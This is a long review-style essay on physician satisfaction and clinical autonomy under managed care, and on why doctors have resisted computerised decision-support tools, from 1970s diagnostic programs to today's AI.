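Doctors might not mind losing control over their work. Derber expected professionals to adapt by taking pride in doing the job well, and McKinlay and Stoeckle thought many doctors would not notice the loss. American researchers have surveyed doctors to find out, mostly while managed care was spreading. A rough comparison was possible then because some doctors had many patients in managed care plans and others had few.

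### Doctors in Arizona

In *Physician satisfaction in a changing health care environment*, Warren, Weitz and Kulis (1998) based a survey of doctors on sociologists' debate about autonomy, authority and dominance. In 1995 they mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of practising doctors in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, and 510 replied (51.5%). Doctors rated from 1 to 5 whether they were satisfied with being a physician today, whether they would still enter medicine if they could start again, and whether they were seriously thinking about leaving clinical practice. The researchers reversed the last rating and combined the three into one score.

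Doctors were more satisfied if they did not have to subordinate their clinical judgement to that of non-physicians, which is close to clinical autonomy. They were also more satisfied if they wrote orders that non-physicians had to follow, which is part of what Freidson meant by dominance. Satisfaction was also higher among doctors who believed that patients had confidence in physicians, a confidence Haug had expected to fade, and among those who got the pay they wanted.

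Doctors' background characteristics did not predict satisfaction, and only two features of their organisations did. Doctors who belonged to independent practice associations, in which doctors keep their own offices but contract with insurers as a group, were more satisfied. Doctors who were paid under an insurer's fee schedule were less satisfied. Both groups treated insured patients under contract, so the terms of the contract may have mattered more than having one.

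*The Impact of Managed Care on Physicians* (Warren, Weitz and Kulis, 1999), a second article from the same survey, compared doctors by the share of their patients in managed care. Doctors with a larger share were less satisfied, even after adjustment for age, sex, specialty, practice size and method of payment. The effect was modest, since on these estimates a doctor whose patients were all in managed care would score about half a standard deviation lower on satisfaction than a doctor with none. The whole model accounted for only about 5% of the variation in satisfaction.

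About 27% of the doctors agreed that they sometimes had to ignore their own judgement and follow the directives of non-physicians, and doctors with more managed care patients agreed more often. One radiologist wrote on the form, "Decisions are made by elementary school dropouts routinely." A primary care doctor with only managed care patients wrote, "Am I upset? No!" and thought medicine had needed to change. Warren and colleagues concluded that managed care doesn't have to make doctors unhappy if they keep control over clinical decisions, schedules and fees, can attract patients in other ways, and believe that patients trust them. They also advised managed care plans to involve doctors in writing treatment protocols and deciding how to use the data collected on them.

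### The rest of the country

Arizona had unusually heavy managed care, so the result might not have held elsewhere. Stoddard and colleagues (2001), in *Managed care, professional autonomy, and income*, used a nationally representative telephone survey of 12,385 doctors from 1996–97, with a response rate of 65%. Doctors who got little of their revenue from managed care reported more clinical freedom than doctors who got a lot, and were more likely to call themselves very satisfied.

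Stoddard and colleagues then put managed care, income and several measures of autonomy into one statistical model. Among doctors who reported equal autonomy, managed care no longer predicted dissatisfaction. It should still have done so if it upset doctors mainly in some other way, such as through paperwork. Autonomy and traditional professional values were the strongest predictors of satisfaction, and relative income also mattered. The researchers concluded that managed care lowers satisfaction by eroding autonomy rather than by cutting income.

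This is the best of the older evidence that autonomy is what matters, but the conclusion assumes that managed care changes autonomy first and that satisfaction follows. Paperwork might instead make doctors miserable, and miserable doctors might rate everything lower, including their autonomy. Their autonomy ratings would then account for part of the paperwork's effect on satisfaction, and the model could give a similar result.

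*Physician Satisfaction under Managed Care*, an analysis of a survey of young doctors, found that those practising under managed care felt less free to choose patients and allocate their time, but freer to use hospital care, tests and procedures. Perhaps they felt freer to order these because their patients' plans would pay for them. Their satisfaction was not uniformly lower.

Doctors' career satisfaction hardly changed nationally between 1997 and 2001. The Harvard Gazette (2003) reported on surveys of more than 12,000 doctors in 1997, 1999 and 2001. Each time, roughly 80% were somewhat or very satisfied with their careers and nearly 18% were dissatisfied.

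### Massachusetts in 1986 and 1997

*Doctor discontent* (Murray, Montgomery and colleagues, 2001) compared surveys of Massachusetts primary care doctors from 1986 and 1997 and found that satisfaction had declined in most areas of practice. It distinguished open practices, which accept patients from many insurers, from closed ones, which work with only one health plan. By 1997 fewer than two-thirds of doctors were satisfied with most areas, and fewer than half were satisfied with the time they spent with patients, according to Relias Media's *Physician dissatisfaction grew over last decade*.

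Some of the discontent concerned insurers' refusals. Relias Media's *Physician dissatisfaction still growing* found that nearly half the doctors in practices with several insurers reported an insurer denying a patient care at least once in the past year. These doctors were highly dissatisfied with insurers' approval procedures, and fewer than half would recommend the plans they worked with.

The Massachusetts researchers had two snapshots of the profession, so they could not tell whether individual doctors had grown unhappier or whether a less contented generation had replaced a happier one. There was also little other evidence to compare with their result. The Norwegian study *Unhappy doctors?* describes a January 2005 literature search that found 41 papers on physician discontent from the previous 25 years. Only five contained original data on doctors' satisfaction, and only the Massachusetts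 paper had evidence of a decline. A single search on two keywords will miss some papers, but much of the talk about unhappy doctors clearly rested on editorials.

The flat national figures are consistent with the fall in Massachusetts. The national surveys began when the Massachusetts comparison ended, so satisfaction may have dropped before 1997 and then levelled off.

### Thirty practices and their computers

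In *Factors Affecting Physician Professional Satisfaction and Their Implications for Patient Care*, Friedberg, Chen and colleagues (2013) studied 30 practices in six states for the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation. The American Medical Association paid for the work. Most of the practices had electronic records by then. The researchers interviewed 220 people, including 108 practising doctors, then sent a survey to 656 doctors at the same practices, and 447 replied.

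Doctors who reported more control over their work were more satisfied. Doctors in physician-owned practices were also more satisfied, but the difference shrank after the researchers adjusted for work control and having a say in strategic decisions. In the interviews, control often meant everyday matters such as choosing an assistant, managing the appointment book or buying an electrocardiogram machine without asking anyone. An administrator whose practice had sold itself to a hospital said that getting a new ultrasound machine, once decided by a shareholders' vote, might now take six months. Other doctors were glad to be rid of these decisions. A primary care doctor in a large group described their attitude as "Leave me alone, I want to do my job."

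The doctors were also more satisfied when they thought they were giving good care, and they complained about whatever got in the way, including insurers that would not pay for necessary treatment. The autonomy surveys don't show whether doctors resent an insurer's refusal because it overrides their decision or because the patient will go without treatment. If their concern is for the patient, they might not mind a constraint that clearly helped patients.

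The RAND team had not planned to make much of electronic records. People in each of the first six practices kept bringing them up, so the researchers added questions for the other 24 practices, 22 of which used electronic records. In those 22, doctors agreed with the following statements:

| Statement about the electronic record | Share of doctors agreeing |
|---|---|
| It improves the quality of care | 61% |
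| It requires me to do tasks that other staff could do | 61% |
| It slows me down when I am providing care | 43% |
| It interferes with communication face to face | 36% |
| I receive an overwhelming number of electronic messages | 31% |
| I prefer paper records | 18% |

Most doctors thought electronic records were good for patients and few wanted to go back to paper, yet many found the records tiring to use. Doctors who said the records slowed them down, sent them too many messages or interfered with their contact with patients were the least likely to be highly satisfied. A cardiologist described the clicks needed to order a handful of tests and asked, "But am I a clerk? No." A primary care doctor said of the reports that kept arriving in the inbox that "the moment you click it, you own it," and worried about being responsible for them.

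The records took away doctors' time and attention, which Schulz and Harrison's breakdown of autonomy places under the nature and volume of tasks. None of the main complaints was that the software overruled a doctor's clinical judgement. Doctors were less satisfied in practices whose records had more functions, but those practices were also less likely to be owned by doctors, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between practices that had used their current system for more than two years and those that had not, which is weak evidence against the idea that doctors just needed time to get used to it.

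Doctors were optimistic about the long run, though. One general surgeon imagined that in ten to twenty years software could reduce an eight-page document to a third of a page, which language-model assistants can now do.

A more recent survey, described in the AMA's *Want happier doctors?*, also found a strong relationship between control and satisfaction, though the researchers acknowledged that they could not establish causation. In the survey, 74.6% of doctors said they had enough control over their clinical schedules, but only 58.3% said they had enough authority over the things they were held accountable for.

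### Do unhappy doctors just report less control?

Nearly all these researchers asked doctors about their satisfaction and their freedom on the same questionnaire. Losing control may make doctors unhappy, but unhappy doctors may also notice restrictions more, and a bad employer may cause both complaints. Doctors who care most about independence probably avoid large organisations, and those who hate their work most may have left medicine before the survey.

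RAND's researchers tried to adjust for temperament by giving doctors a standard questionnaire on optimism and asking them to rate common experiences, such as airport security screening. A doctor who rates the airport harshly probably rates most things harshly. The link between control over work and satisfaction remained after this adjustment. The method is clever, but it cannot remove the effect of a bad year at work. A cheerful doctor who rates airports fairly may still give low ratings to everything about a job that has become unpleasant.

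Some questionnaires count autonomy as part of satisfaction. *Measures, Methods, and Models of Doctor Satisfaction* (Konrad, 2015) describes a job satisfaction scale, widely used in Britain, that adds up ten items, one of which is freedom to choose one's own method of working. The Physician Worklife Study, a large American project that Konrad worked on, also treated autonomy as one of ten facets of satisfaction. Correlating autonomy with a total of this kind means partly correlating it with itself. The three statements in the Arizona survey avoid this problem because none of them mentions control.

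The British scale has another weakness for studying employed doctors. When researchers adapted it from industry, they dropped the items about a worker's immediate supervisor and about how well management runs the firm, because these did not seem to suit a doctor in solo practice. The scale therefore has no item where an employed doctor could report dissatisfaction with management.

Konrad describes an experiment that gets around most of these problems. The Healthy Workplace Study randomly assigned 34 clinics that had volunteered to an intervention or control group. Each clinic in the intervention group received a two-page summary of problems its staff had identified, and the staff then designed and carried out their own changes. Stress stayed the same, but burnout fell and satisfaction rose. The trial is good evidence that letting clinicians redesign their own work can make them happier.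 It cannot separate the benefit of choosing the changes from the benefit of the changes themselves, and it provides little evidence about control over the treatment of individual patients.

### Light's objections

Under Light's theory of countervailing powers, doctors can be expected to lose some control after a period of dominance. But Light doubts that much of this research measures anything clear, because researchers use the same words for different things, often in small local studies done once. Light's main example is a paper by Lawrence Casalino and Jay Crosson, who defined dissatisfaction to include burnout, depression, stress and poor self-care, and then described doctors suffering from burnout, depression and poor self-care as a result of it.

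Surveys can be used to argue that doctors are miserable or that they are fine, depending on what they ask and how they count the answers. In a review of earlier surveys, RAND's researchers found that between 79% and 84% of American doctors were satisfied if "somewhat satisfied" counted, and between 38% and 43% if only the top answer did. Light quotes a newspaper article in which 6% of doctors described their morale as positive. All of these figures could be accurate. Konrad describes burnout as a combination of emotional exhaustion, a callous attitude to patients and a feeling of achieving little, and a doctor can be exhausted and still glad to have gone into medicine.

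Light also objects to starting from doctors' feelings at all. Light thinks much of the research assumes that doctors were happy when nobody questioned them. Whether or not they were, the quality of care varied greatly in that period, and outcomes kept improving as doctors lost some of their freedom. The objection doesn't require that the constraints caused the improvement, only that outcomes did not get worse.

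Konrad describes a study of 119 American clinics that gives Light some support. Time pressure, chaotic workplaces and lack of control were associated with dissatisfaction, stress and burnout among doctors, but doctors with these problems did not give measurably worse care. Konrad suggests that doctors act as buffers between bad conditions and their patients. However, the dissatisfied, stressed and burned-out doctors were more likely to plan to leave, and the study was too short to show what happened to patients when doctors left.

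Light's argument that doctors' wellbeing matters little to patients is less convincing. Light cites an intensive care reform that ended extended shifts and reduced serious errors from 13.6% to 10.0%, and suspects that relieving other symptoms of burnout would also produce only small improvements. But a reduction of about a quarter in serious errors is not small. Long shifts also cause fatigue, so the example is weak evidence about doctors who sleep well but resent their insurers.

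Friedberg and colleagues instead treat a doctor's dissatisfaction as a possible warning of poor care, provided the doctor is right about the cause. Investigating the complaint is then more useful than trying to raise the satisfaction score. This also seems the better approach to complaints about decision tools, since a doctor who says a sepsis alarm goes off too often may be protecting their authority or may be correct.

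Light wants studies that follow the same doctors as one thing changes. Light also points to places where doctors accepted accountability without becoming miserable. In British Columbia, government administrators and family doctors redesigned primary care together, and within about eight years burned-out doctors found their practices fulfilling again. Light gives a similar account of Intermountain Healthcare in Utah and Idaho. These are hand-picked successes, but they are consistent with the results of the Healthy Workplace trial.

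### Where AI is in use

Doctors have adopted AI faster than researchers have studied its effect on them. The share of American doctors using it in their practices rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026). *A Scoping Review of the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Physician Burnout* narrowed 443 articles to eight, all of which concerned charting and none diagnosis or treatment. The reviewers thought that AI could do a lot to reduce burnout, which would fit RAND's findings on electronic records, since software that writes notes takes over work that doctors never wanted. But this evidence has little bearing on whether doctors would welcome help with decisions.

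*Association between an AI-decision support tool and physician outcomes* (Mahmud, Simanonok and colleagues, 2026) examined MedPearl, a decision support tool built into the electronic record of a large American health system. Among 2,696 clinicians who answered a staff survey, use of the tool was associated with perceived control over work and with organisational fairness, though the pattern differed by sex and specialty. This is the most direct evidence so far, but the association may run the other way, since clinicians who already have more control over their day may also have more time to open the tool.

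*AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* compared assessments based on the usual referral information alone with assessments for which an AI intake tool had added a structured summary. Clinicians reported better wellbeing, better task performance and less mental effort when they had the summary, especially if they had heavy caseloads. A tool that only supplies information is at A0, the lowest level of Liu and Liu's scale, where the threat to a clinician's judgement is smallest. Both studies report associations, and Sucharitrak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, gives randomised trials the most weight and treats non-randomised studies as lower-certainty evidence.

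Reviews of workload do not show whether doctors are less satisfied when they lose control over decisions. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, draws on scales of workload, burnout, anxiety and usability. A tool could improve scores on all of these scales while its owner took over decisions that doctors used to make.

In a survey covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption but dissatisfied with employers' approach*, 71% of doctors said they had little or no influence over the choice of AI tools, and 81% were frustrated with their organisation's approach to AI. Some 67% said that more influence would make them more satisfied with their jobs. People can misjudge what would make them happier, but the Healthy Workplace trial suggests that these doctors may be right.

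There is no sign so far of a general collapse in morale. Physician burnout fell to nearly 42% in 2025, according to the AMA's *Physician burnout rate continues to decline, falling to nearly 42%*, which draws on nearly 19,000 responses from 106 health systems and other organisations. The organisations chose to take part, so they may not be representative, and too much else was changing in those years to tell whether AI affected the rate.

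The older studies suggest that doctors will probably be less satisfied if they have to follow a tool against their own judgement, particularly if no one they regard as a colleague helped set it up. The studies give no similar reason to expect dissatisfaction with advice that doctors can freely ignore, unless they have to spend their evenings checking it. The managed care surveys don't show how doctors will feel about being constrained by something with more medical knowledge than they have, since few doctors in 1995 thought that of an insurer's reviewer. If satisfaction depends on giving good care, a tool that is usually right could please the doctors who have to follow it, but it could also leave them feeling that the good care is no longer their own work.

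Hospitals could find out fairly easily, since many already survey their clinicians and their software records who uses which tool. They could ask the same doctors the same questions before and after a tool becomes compulsory. These could include the Arizona question about having to ignore one's own clinical judgement, with "software" in place of "nonphysicians".

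## Why did doctors resist decision tools before modern AI?

Resistance to a decision tool means refusing it, ignoring it, working around it or organising against it, and doctors may have good or bad reasons for doing so. People who install these tools often explain refusals by saying that doctors are defending their autonomy. Doctors do have reason to resent software that gives advice about their patients, but this explanation is also convenient for anyone who has just bought an expensive system, because it blames the doctors.

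Doctors' resistance has at least four other possible explanations. The advice may be wrong, the tool may take more time than it saves, it may fit badly with how doctors actually work, or doctors may distrust whoever imposed it. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions. If doctors mostly defend their autonomy, they should resist even quick and accurate tools, and put up with slow ones that leave their judgement alone. If they mostly mind the extra work, they should do the opposite.

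*Clinical practice improvement and redesign*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, observes that hospitals automated their laboratories with little controversy, while decision support stayed controversial. This contrast supports the view that doctors resisted decision tools to protect their autonomy. But laboratory automation gave doctors nothing new to type, so the extra work of data entry could also explain the difference.

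### Diagnostic computers

Around 1970 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds wrote a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. Some causes, such as appendicitis, need an operation and others do not, and surgeons often had to guess. The program started from how common each disease had been among earlier patients and adjusted for each of the new patient's symptoms. For example, if a symptom occurs in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of patients with harmless pain, finding it triples the odds of appendicitis over harmless pain. In a 1972 trial with 304 patients, the program was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor on the case.

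An early computer program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain never became routine in most hospitals, although doctors were willing to use it. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams and colleagues, 1986) reports a test in eight centres, where more than 250 doctors used the program in 75% of the cases in which they could have. The share of initial diagnoses that were correct rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and operations that found nothing wrong fell by almost half. Part of the gain probably came from the structured form on which doctors recorded their findings, which a hospital could adopt without the computer.

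MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, chose antibiotics for serious infections. In a blinded 1979 evaluation, experts rated its choices at least as highly as those of Stanford's own specialists, but no ward used it routinely. A consultation meant typing answers to a long series of questions at a terminal, which could take half an hour. Doctors may well have resented MYCIN's advice, but few ever had a practical chance to refuse it.

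In *Rationalizing Medical Work* (1997), Marc Berg, a Dutch researcher who studied decision tools by watching medical work, asked how the tools and workplaces change each other. He thought that both advocates and critics of the tools were asking the wrong question. The Leeds program, for example, can't calculate anything until every doctor examines the abdomen in the same way and agrees on what counts as tenderness, so the staff have to change their habits. The builders then have to adapt the program by dropping questions that nobody answers reliably and collecting new figures wherever the local mix of diseases differs from that in Leeds.

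If Berg is right that decision tools and the staff who use them change each other, much of what managers call resistance is staff reshaping a tool so they can use it. Moja, Liberati and colleagues (2014), in *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of computerized clinical decision support systems*, draw on Berg to argue that hospitals accept a technology through negotiation between professions, and that designers cannot supply a good "fit" in advance. Berg also saw decision tools as part of a much older political ambition to make medical decisions less discretionary, so he thought the threat doctors saw was real. His approach describes mutual change very well but does not measure how much discretion anyone lost.

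### Guidelines and "cookbook medicine"

Much decision software presents clinical guidelines, which doctors were arguing about before most of them had such software. Evidence-based medicine, a movement that took off in the 1990s, asked doctors to base their decisions on research, especially clinical trials. Critics called it cookbook medicine, meaning that doctors would follow a recipe regardless of the patient. David Sackett and colleagues (1996) rejected this criticism in *Evidence based medicine: what it is and what it isn't*, arguing that doctors must combine research with clinical experience and the patient's wishes.

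Moja and colleagues cite a survey by Christakis and Rivara in which doctors disliked guidelines and thought they could devalue a doctor's ability to decide what was best for a patient. They also cite Bhandari and colleagues, who found that surgical trainees held back from evidence-based practices for fear of how senior staff would react. The autonomy explanation therefore differs by seniority, because a guideline limits a consultant's freedom but gives a trainee grounds to question a senior's decision.

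In *The Gold Standard* (2003), Stefan Timmermans and Marc Berg took up the charge that guidelines turn medicine into cookbook work. They had earlier studied protocols for resuscitation and cancer trials, and found that staff constantly departed from them in small ways. A doctor might treat a blood count just under the limit as good enough to continue chemotherapy, because stopping would have harmed the patient and ruined the trial. These departures kept the protocols workable, since a protocol that allowed none would soon have been impossible to apply to some patient. The cookbook comparison is therefore misleading about how people use guidelines, but it raises a real worry about software, which can make small departures harder or record each one.

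Like Freidson, Timmermans and Berg thought that standards could strengthen the profession as a whole, since doctors write most guidelines themselves.

Stephen Harrison and Waqar Ahmad (2000) were more pessimistic about doctors' freedom. In *Medical Autonomy and the UK State 1975 to 2025* they described "scientific-bureaucratic medicine", which is scientific because its knowledge comes from accumulated research rather than a doctor's own cases, and bureaucratic because that knowledge reaches the doctor as rules. They judged that doctors had lost ground on clinical decisions and in the profession's dealings with government, but very little on the biomedical model, the assumption that illness is a malfunction of the body for doctors to treat. They expected the rules to keep spreading.

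Their forecast was largely right about the systems for regulating doctors. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which the government set up in 1999, has published hundreds of guidelines. From 2004, part of general practitioners' pay depended on meeting clinical targets, and since 2012 doctors have had to renew their licence to practise every five years. The forecast was also right about the biomedical model, which AI tools that read scans and blood results do not challenge.

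They were less right that doctors would have to obey. NICE still tells doctors that its guidelines do not override their responsibility to decide what suits the individual patient. Doctors in Britain and elsewhere have also kept much of their freedom to ignore computerised advice, and they have used that freedom.

### The revolt at Cedars-Sinai

Doctors usually resist decision tools individually, but those at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, the largest private hospital in the western United States, resisted as a group.

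Cedars-Sinai wanted its doctors to stop writing orders on paper and use computerised physician order entry instead. With these systems, a doctor types each order for a drug or test into a computer, which can check it for errors and dangerous drug interactions. American hospitals were under pressure to install them. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine concluded that up to 98,000 patients a year died in hospitals from avoidable errors, and a California law of 2000 required hospitals to have formal plans for reducing medication errors by 2005. Most hospitals bought a commercial product. Cedars-Sinai wrote its own, called Patient Care Expert or PCX, according to an Associated Press report in DocNotes' *Cedars Sinai Medical Center suspends CPOE* (2003).

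PCX went live in October 2002, and doctors began complaining almost immediately. In the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Doctors Making Transition Into Paperless World*, they said that prescriptions that had taken seconds by hand now took minutes. Others told reporters that the system was dangerous. "The PCX system is presenting too many safety issues," said the cardiologist Mark Urman, who wanted the hospital to put it on hold until it was improved. The hospital gave in and suspended PCX in January 2003. It had spent $34 million, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *When designing EMRs, don't leave docs out of loop*.

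Cedars-Sinai then struggled to restart its computerized order entry system. Managers gave the computer department three months to plan how to proceed with an in-house system, and a subcommittee considered alternatives but chose none. California Healthline's *Cedars-Sinai Will Not Restart Computer Physician Order Entry System Before 2006* reports that the hospital ruled out a return before that year.

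Every one of the rival explanations has some support here:

- **Extra work.** The complaint about minutes and seconds is specific, and Cedars-Sinai was not unusual in this. California Health Care Foundation's *Computerized Physician* (2017) says that hospitals have struggled to get doctors to learn a process that takes longer than pen and paper.
- **Poor fit.** The hospital's own review found problems with both clinical and administrative workflows, as eWeek's *CPOE Failure Offers Lessons* (2004) reported.
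- **Bad advice.** The Hospitalist lists intrusive queries from the decision support among the explanations people have offered, along with inadequate training.
- **Distrust of whoever imposed it.** Only a fraction of the doctors had helped to develop a system that changed how all of them worked, according to California Healthline's *Newspapers Look at Challenges of Establishing Electronic Health Record Systems*.

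David Brailer, then the federal government's coordinator for health information technology, gave the best statement of the autonomy explanation. He said that up to 30% of health information technology projects fail, and described them as a move from a "freewheeling environment" to very controlled processes, which generally leave little room for a clinician's instinct and judgement.

Concern for autonomy probably explains less of this revolt than the problems the doctors complained about. Urman asked for a better system, not a return to paper. The safety complaint was plausible, although doctors have a motive to cite safety whatever their real grievance, because it is hard to oppose. In 2005 Han and colleagues reported in *Pediatrics* that the death rate among children transferred to a Pittsburgh hospital had risen from 2.8% to 6.6% after it introduced a commercial order system. Staff could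 no longer order drugs before a child arrived, and typing kept them away from the bedside. A Seattle hospital later installed the same software with more preparation and saw no such rise.

A comparison with Boston also counts against autonomy as the main cause. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center introduced computerised ordering in 2001. After that, most areas of the hospital had no handwritten orders, except on two days when its network failed. Doctors there gave up the same freedom without a revolt. In the blog GeekDoctor (2008), the hospital's information chief blamed disasters like the one in Los Angeles on bad software that hospitals had implemented badly. He had an interest in saying so because he had run a system that worked, but anyone who mainly blames the loss of autonomy still has to explain why that system worked.

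The Los Angeles doctors' independence from the hospital, a different kind of autonomy, helps explain why they won. American hospitals traditionally grant independent doctors the privilege of treating patients there, and a hospital that offends them risks losing their patients. Salaried junior doctors could have had the same complaints and still had to keep using the computer system.

### Alerts that doctors ignore

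Doctors usually resist quietly, by dismissing a warning and going ahead with the order. Moja and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians ignored up to 96% of alerts. Yet clinicians support prescribing alerts in principle, according to *On the alert*, a report from a European workshop.

Many of the alerts deserve to be ignored. Opioids commonly cause itching, and hospital staff have often recorded that as an allergy. A clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* described having to state, at every new opioid order, that the allergy wasn't real. The software also breaks without anyone noticing. In PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, most of the medical informatics chiefs surveyed reported at least one malfunction in their health system in the previous year. Some malfunctions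 followed software updates, and others happened because someone had switched a rule on or off by mistake.

Joan Ash and colleagues (2007), in *Some unintended consequences of clinical decision support systems*, sorted 47 examples of such trouble into six themes. The illustrations here are invented:

- *People's roles disappear or shift.* A pharmacist used to phone about a doubtful dose, and now everybody assumes that the computer has checked it. An NHS alert for kidney injury later raised similar questions about who should respond.
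- *The content goes out of date.* The guideline changed in spring and the alert still recommends the old drug.
- *The content is inappropriate.* A cancer ward gets warnings about doses that are normal for cancer.
- *The system is rigid.* The doctor cannot proceed without choosing a reason from a list that does not contain the real one.
- *Alerts cause fatigue.* After forty pointless warnings the doctor dismisses the forty-first, which mattered.
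- *The presentation invites errors.* Two patients' names sit next to each other in a menu.

Only the changes in roles and the rigidity have much to do with autonomy. The rest would annoy even someone who had no objection to taking advice from a computer.

A high override rate does not show that doctors are right, though, because doctors who learn to dismiss bad alerts apparently dismiss many good ones too. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) reports that clinicians overrode about half of the alerts and classifies only about half of those overrides as appropriate.

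Doctors have resisted decision tools even when the advice was good. One example is the Wells criteria, a short checklist that estimates how likely a patient is to have a blood clot in the lung, which can be fatal, before doctors look for it with a CT scan. Using the checklist cuts scans by 25% without causing doctors to miss more clots. To find out why clinicians skip it, Richardson, Dauber-Decker and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 emergency clinicians in New York who had used a tool built on the checklist, for *Barriers to the Use of Clinical Decision Support for the Evaluation of Pulmonary Embolism*.

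The clinicians were short of time. They worried about missing a clot, more because of lawsuits and internal reviews than for the patient's sake. Colleagues and patients expected a scan. Some clinicians distrusted the checklist because it left out risk factors such as contraceptive pills. One said, "I have done the scoring in my head." None of the six barriers identified was a threat to autonomy as such.

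Some clinicians had also forgotten why the estimate mattered. One thought the odds of a clot before a scan were irrelevant because the scan either shows a clot or doesn't. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 patients have a clot, and that the scan detects 90% of clots but wrongly reports one in 5% of the other patients. There will be 18 correct positive results and 49 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of the patients who then start blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding, will not need them. Neither a redesigned screen nor more respect for doctors' autonomy would fix this misunderstanding. The clinician who does the scoring mentally may still be claiming a kind of autonomy without using the word, but this is hard to tell from 12 interviews.

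### Refusing a tool as good practice

Trisha Greenhalgh, Rob Stones and Deborah Swinglehurst (2014) objected to the word "resistance" when it means a fault in the user. In *Choose and Book: A sociological analysis of 'resistance' to an expert system*, they studied a program that the English Department of Health introduced in 2004 to let general practitioners and patients book hospital appointments from the surgery. Despite political pressure and financial incentives, many doctors used it reluctantly or not at all, and policymakers attributed this to clinician resistance. The researchers watched and filmed consultations in four general practices and interviewed staff.

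The study found that people were resisting four things. Some objected to the policy of patient choice that the program represented. Others could not make the program work in the time and space they had. Doctors objected that it interfered with their judgement about individual patients, and staff disliked how it changed their relationships with patients and one another.

The program assumed that sick people would compare hospitals as shoppers do, using standard information. But a frail patient of 84 may want to know where her doctor thinks she should go. The doctor may know which consultant treated her husband kindly and which hospital her daughter can drive to. A list of hospitals and dates would not answer her question, and a doctor who writes an old-fashioned referral letter instead is arguably doing the job better. Greenhalgh and colleagues concluded that incentives and training would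 not remove this kind of resistance, because some of it came from doctors' beliefs about good care.

The argument is convincing, but it has limits. Choose and Book arranged appointments and gave no clinical advice, so refusing it put few patients at risk. Evidence from only four practices can show that refusal is sometimes sound, but not how often. Any doctor can also describe a habit as a judgement. A condition that Funer and Wiesing propose in the ethics of AI helps to tell the two apart, because it requires the doctor to have a reason to think that the tool is wrong for this patient. The letter for the frail patient meets that condition, but a scan that an emergency doctor orders for fear of a lawsuit does not.

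### Do doctors who feel threatened refuse more often?

Zhiping Walter and Melissa Succi Lopez tested the autonomy explanation directly in *Physician acceptance of information technologies* (2008). They asked practising doctors about electronic records and decision support, and measured how strongly the doctors believed that a system would reduce their control over their work. They called this a threat to "professional autonomy", though what they measured is closer to clinical autonomy. Doctors who perceived a greater threat thought the system less useful and were less willing to use it.

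Autonomy matters, at least to what doctors say they intend to do. The survey doesn't show why. Doctors who feel threatened by a tool may look for faults in it, but doctors with good reason to think a tool is useless will also feel threatened, because being made to use it is a real loss of control.

Liberati, Ruggiero and colleagues (2017), in *What hinders the uptake of computerized decision support systems in hospitals?*, explored how the obstacles change. They interviewed 13 doctors, 8 nurses, 5 managers and 4 computer staff in four Italian hospitals, two of which already had decision support. They grouped what people said into six "positions", running from little sense of control over the tool to a great deal:

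| Position | How people see the tool | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Doctors as artisans | Irrelevant to a craft that one learns by watching experts | Distrust of research evidence and of computers |
| 2. Either me or it | A rival that dictates decisions | Fear for autonomy, and of lawyers, judges and nurses using the tool against the doctor |
| 3. Who controls the controller? | The work of people who may be good or bad at it | Doubt about who chose the evidence |
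| 4. Useful, but not for me | Excellent for juniors, or for some other specialty | No experience of using it |
| 5. Just a machine | A fallible second check | Too many alerts, poor links to the patient record |
| 6. Shared learning | Something the staff can improve together | Keeping it up to date |

A doctor in position 2 called it "humiliating to think that we can be substituted by a computer". A surgeon imagined a nurse pointing out that, according to the system, the doctor had made a mistake. In position 5, a nurse described the system as a quick way to double-check a prescription and said that most doctors didn't mind the questions. The obstacle there was the familiar problem of useless alerts. A doctor explained that if five alerts appear each time and "four and a half are useless", people stop reading them.

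The researchers warn against reading the table as a series of stages that hospitals pass through with experience. People in the same hospital held different positions, one person could voice several, and nobody thought their own hospital had reached position 6. Still, the doctors quoted on humiliation and legal danger worked in a hospital without the tool, while those quoted in position 5 worked in hospitals that had it. Using a tool may reduce these fears, but hospitals with less fearful doctors may also have installed one sooner.

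### What the reviews find now

In *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025) reviewed 67 papers on hospital tools. They sorted the findings into 70 points of measurement by how long each tool had been in use, from the first day to 18 years. Problems with the tool's design were a barrier at 31 of these points, and poor compatibility with people's work at 28. Beliefs about the tool, which include autonomy, trust and general attitude, were a barrier at only 4.

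The barriers also changed over time. In the first six months, clinicians complained that they could not see how the tool worked and that they lacked instructions. Worries about the accuracy of the tool's data appeared after about seven months, perhaps because users by then knew enough to question it. Between two and five years, clinicians often combined the advice with their own judgement and rejected it when the two differed. Reports of people working around a tool's limitations came mostly after five years. Nurses typically liked the tools more than doctors did, and junior doctors more than senior ones, perhaps because senior staff have more to defend or need less help.

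These figures probably understate doctors' concern about autonomy. All the tools were already in use, and the Italian interviews suggest that the fear of losing autonomy is worst before a tool is introduced. Hospitals may also have dropped the tools doctors hated most before anybody studied them. Newton and colleagues excluded 196 otherwise suitable papers that did not report how long the tool had been in use.

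Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, combined 55 trials in which clinicians were free to ignore the tool. On average, clinicians used it on 34.2% of the occasions when they could have, though the true average could plausibly lie between 23% and 47%. Only about one in eight otherwise eligible trials had reported use at all.

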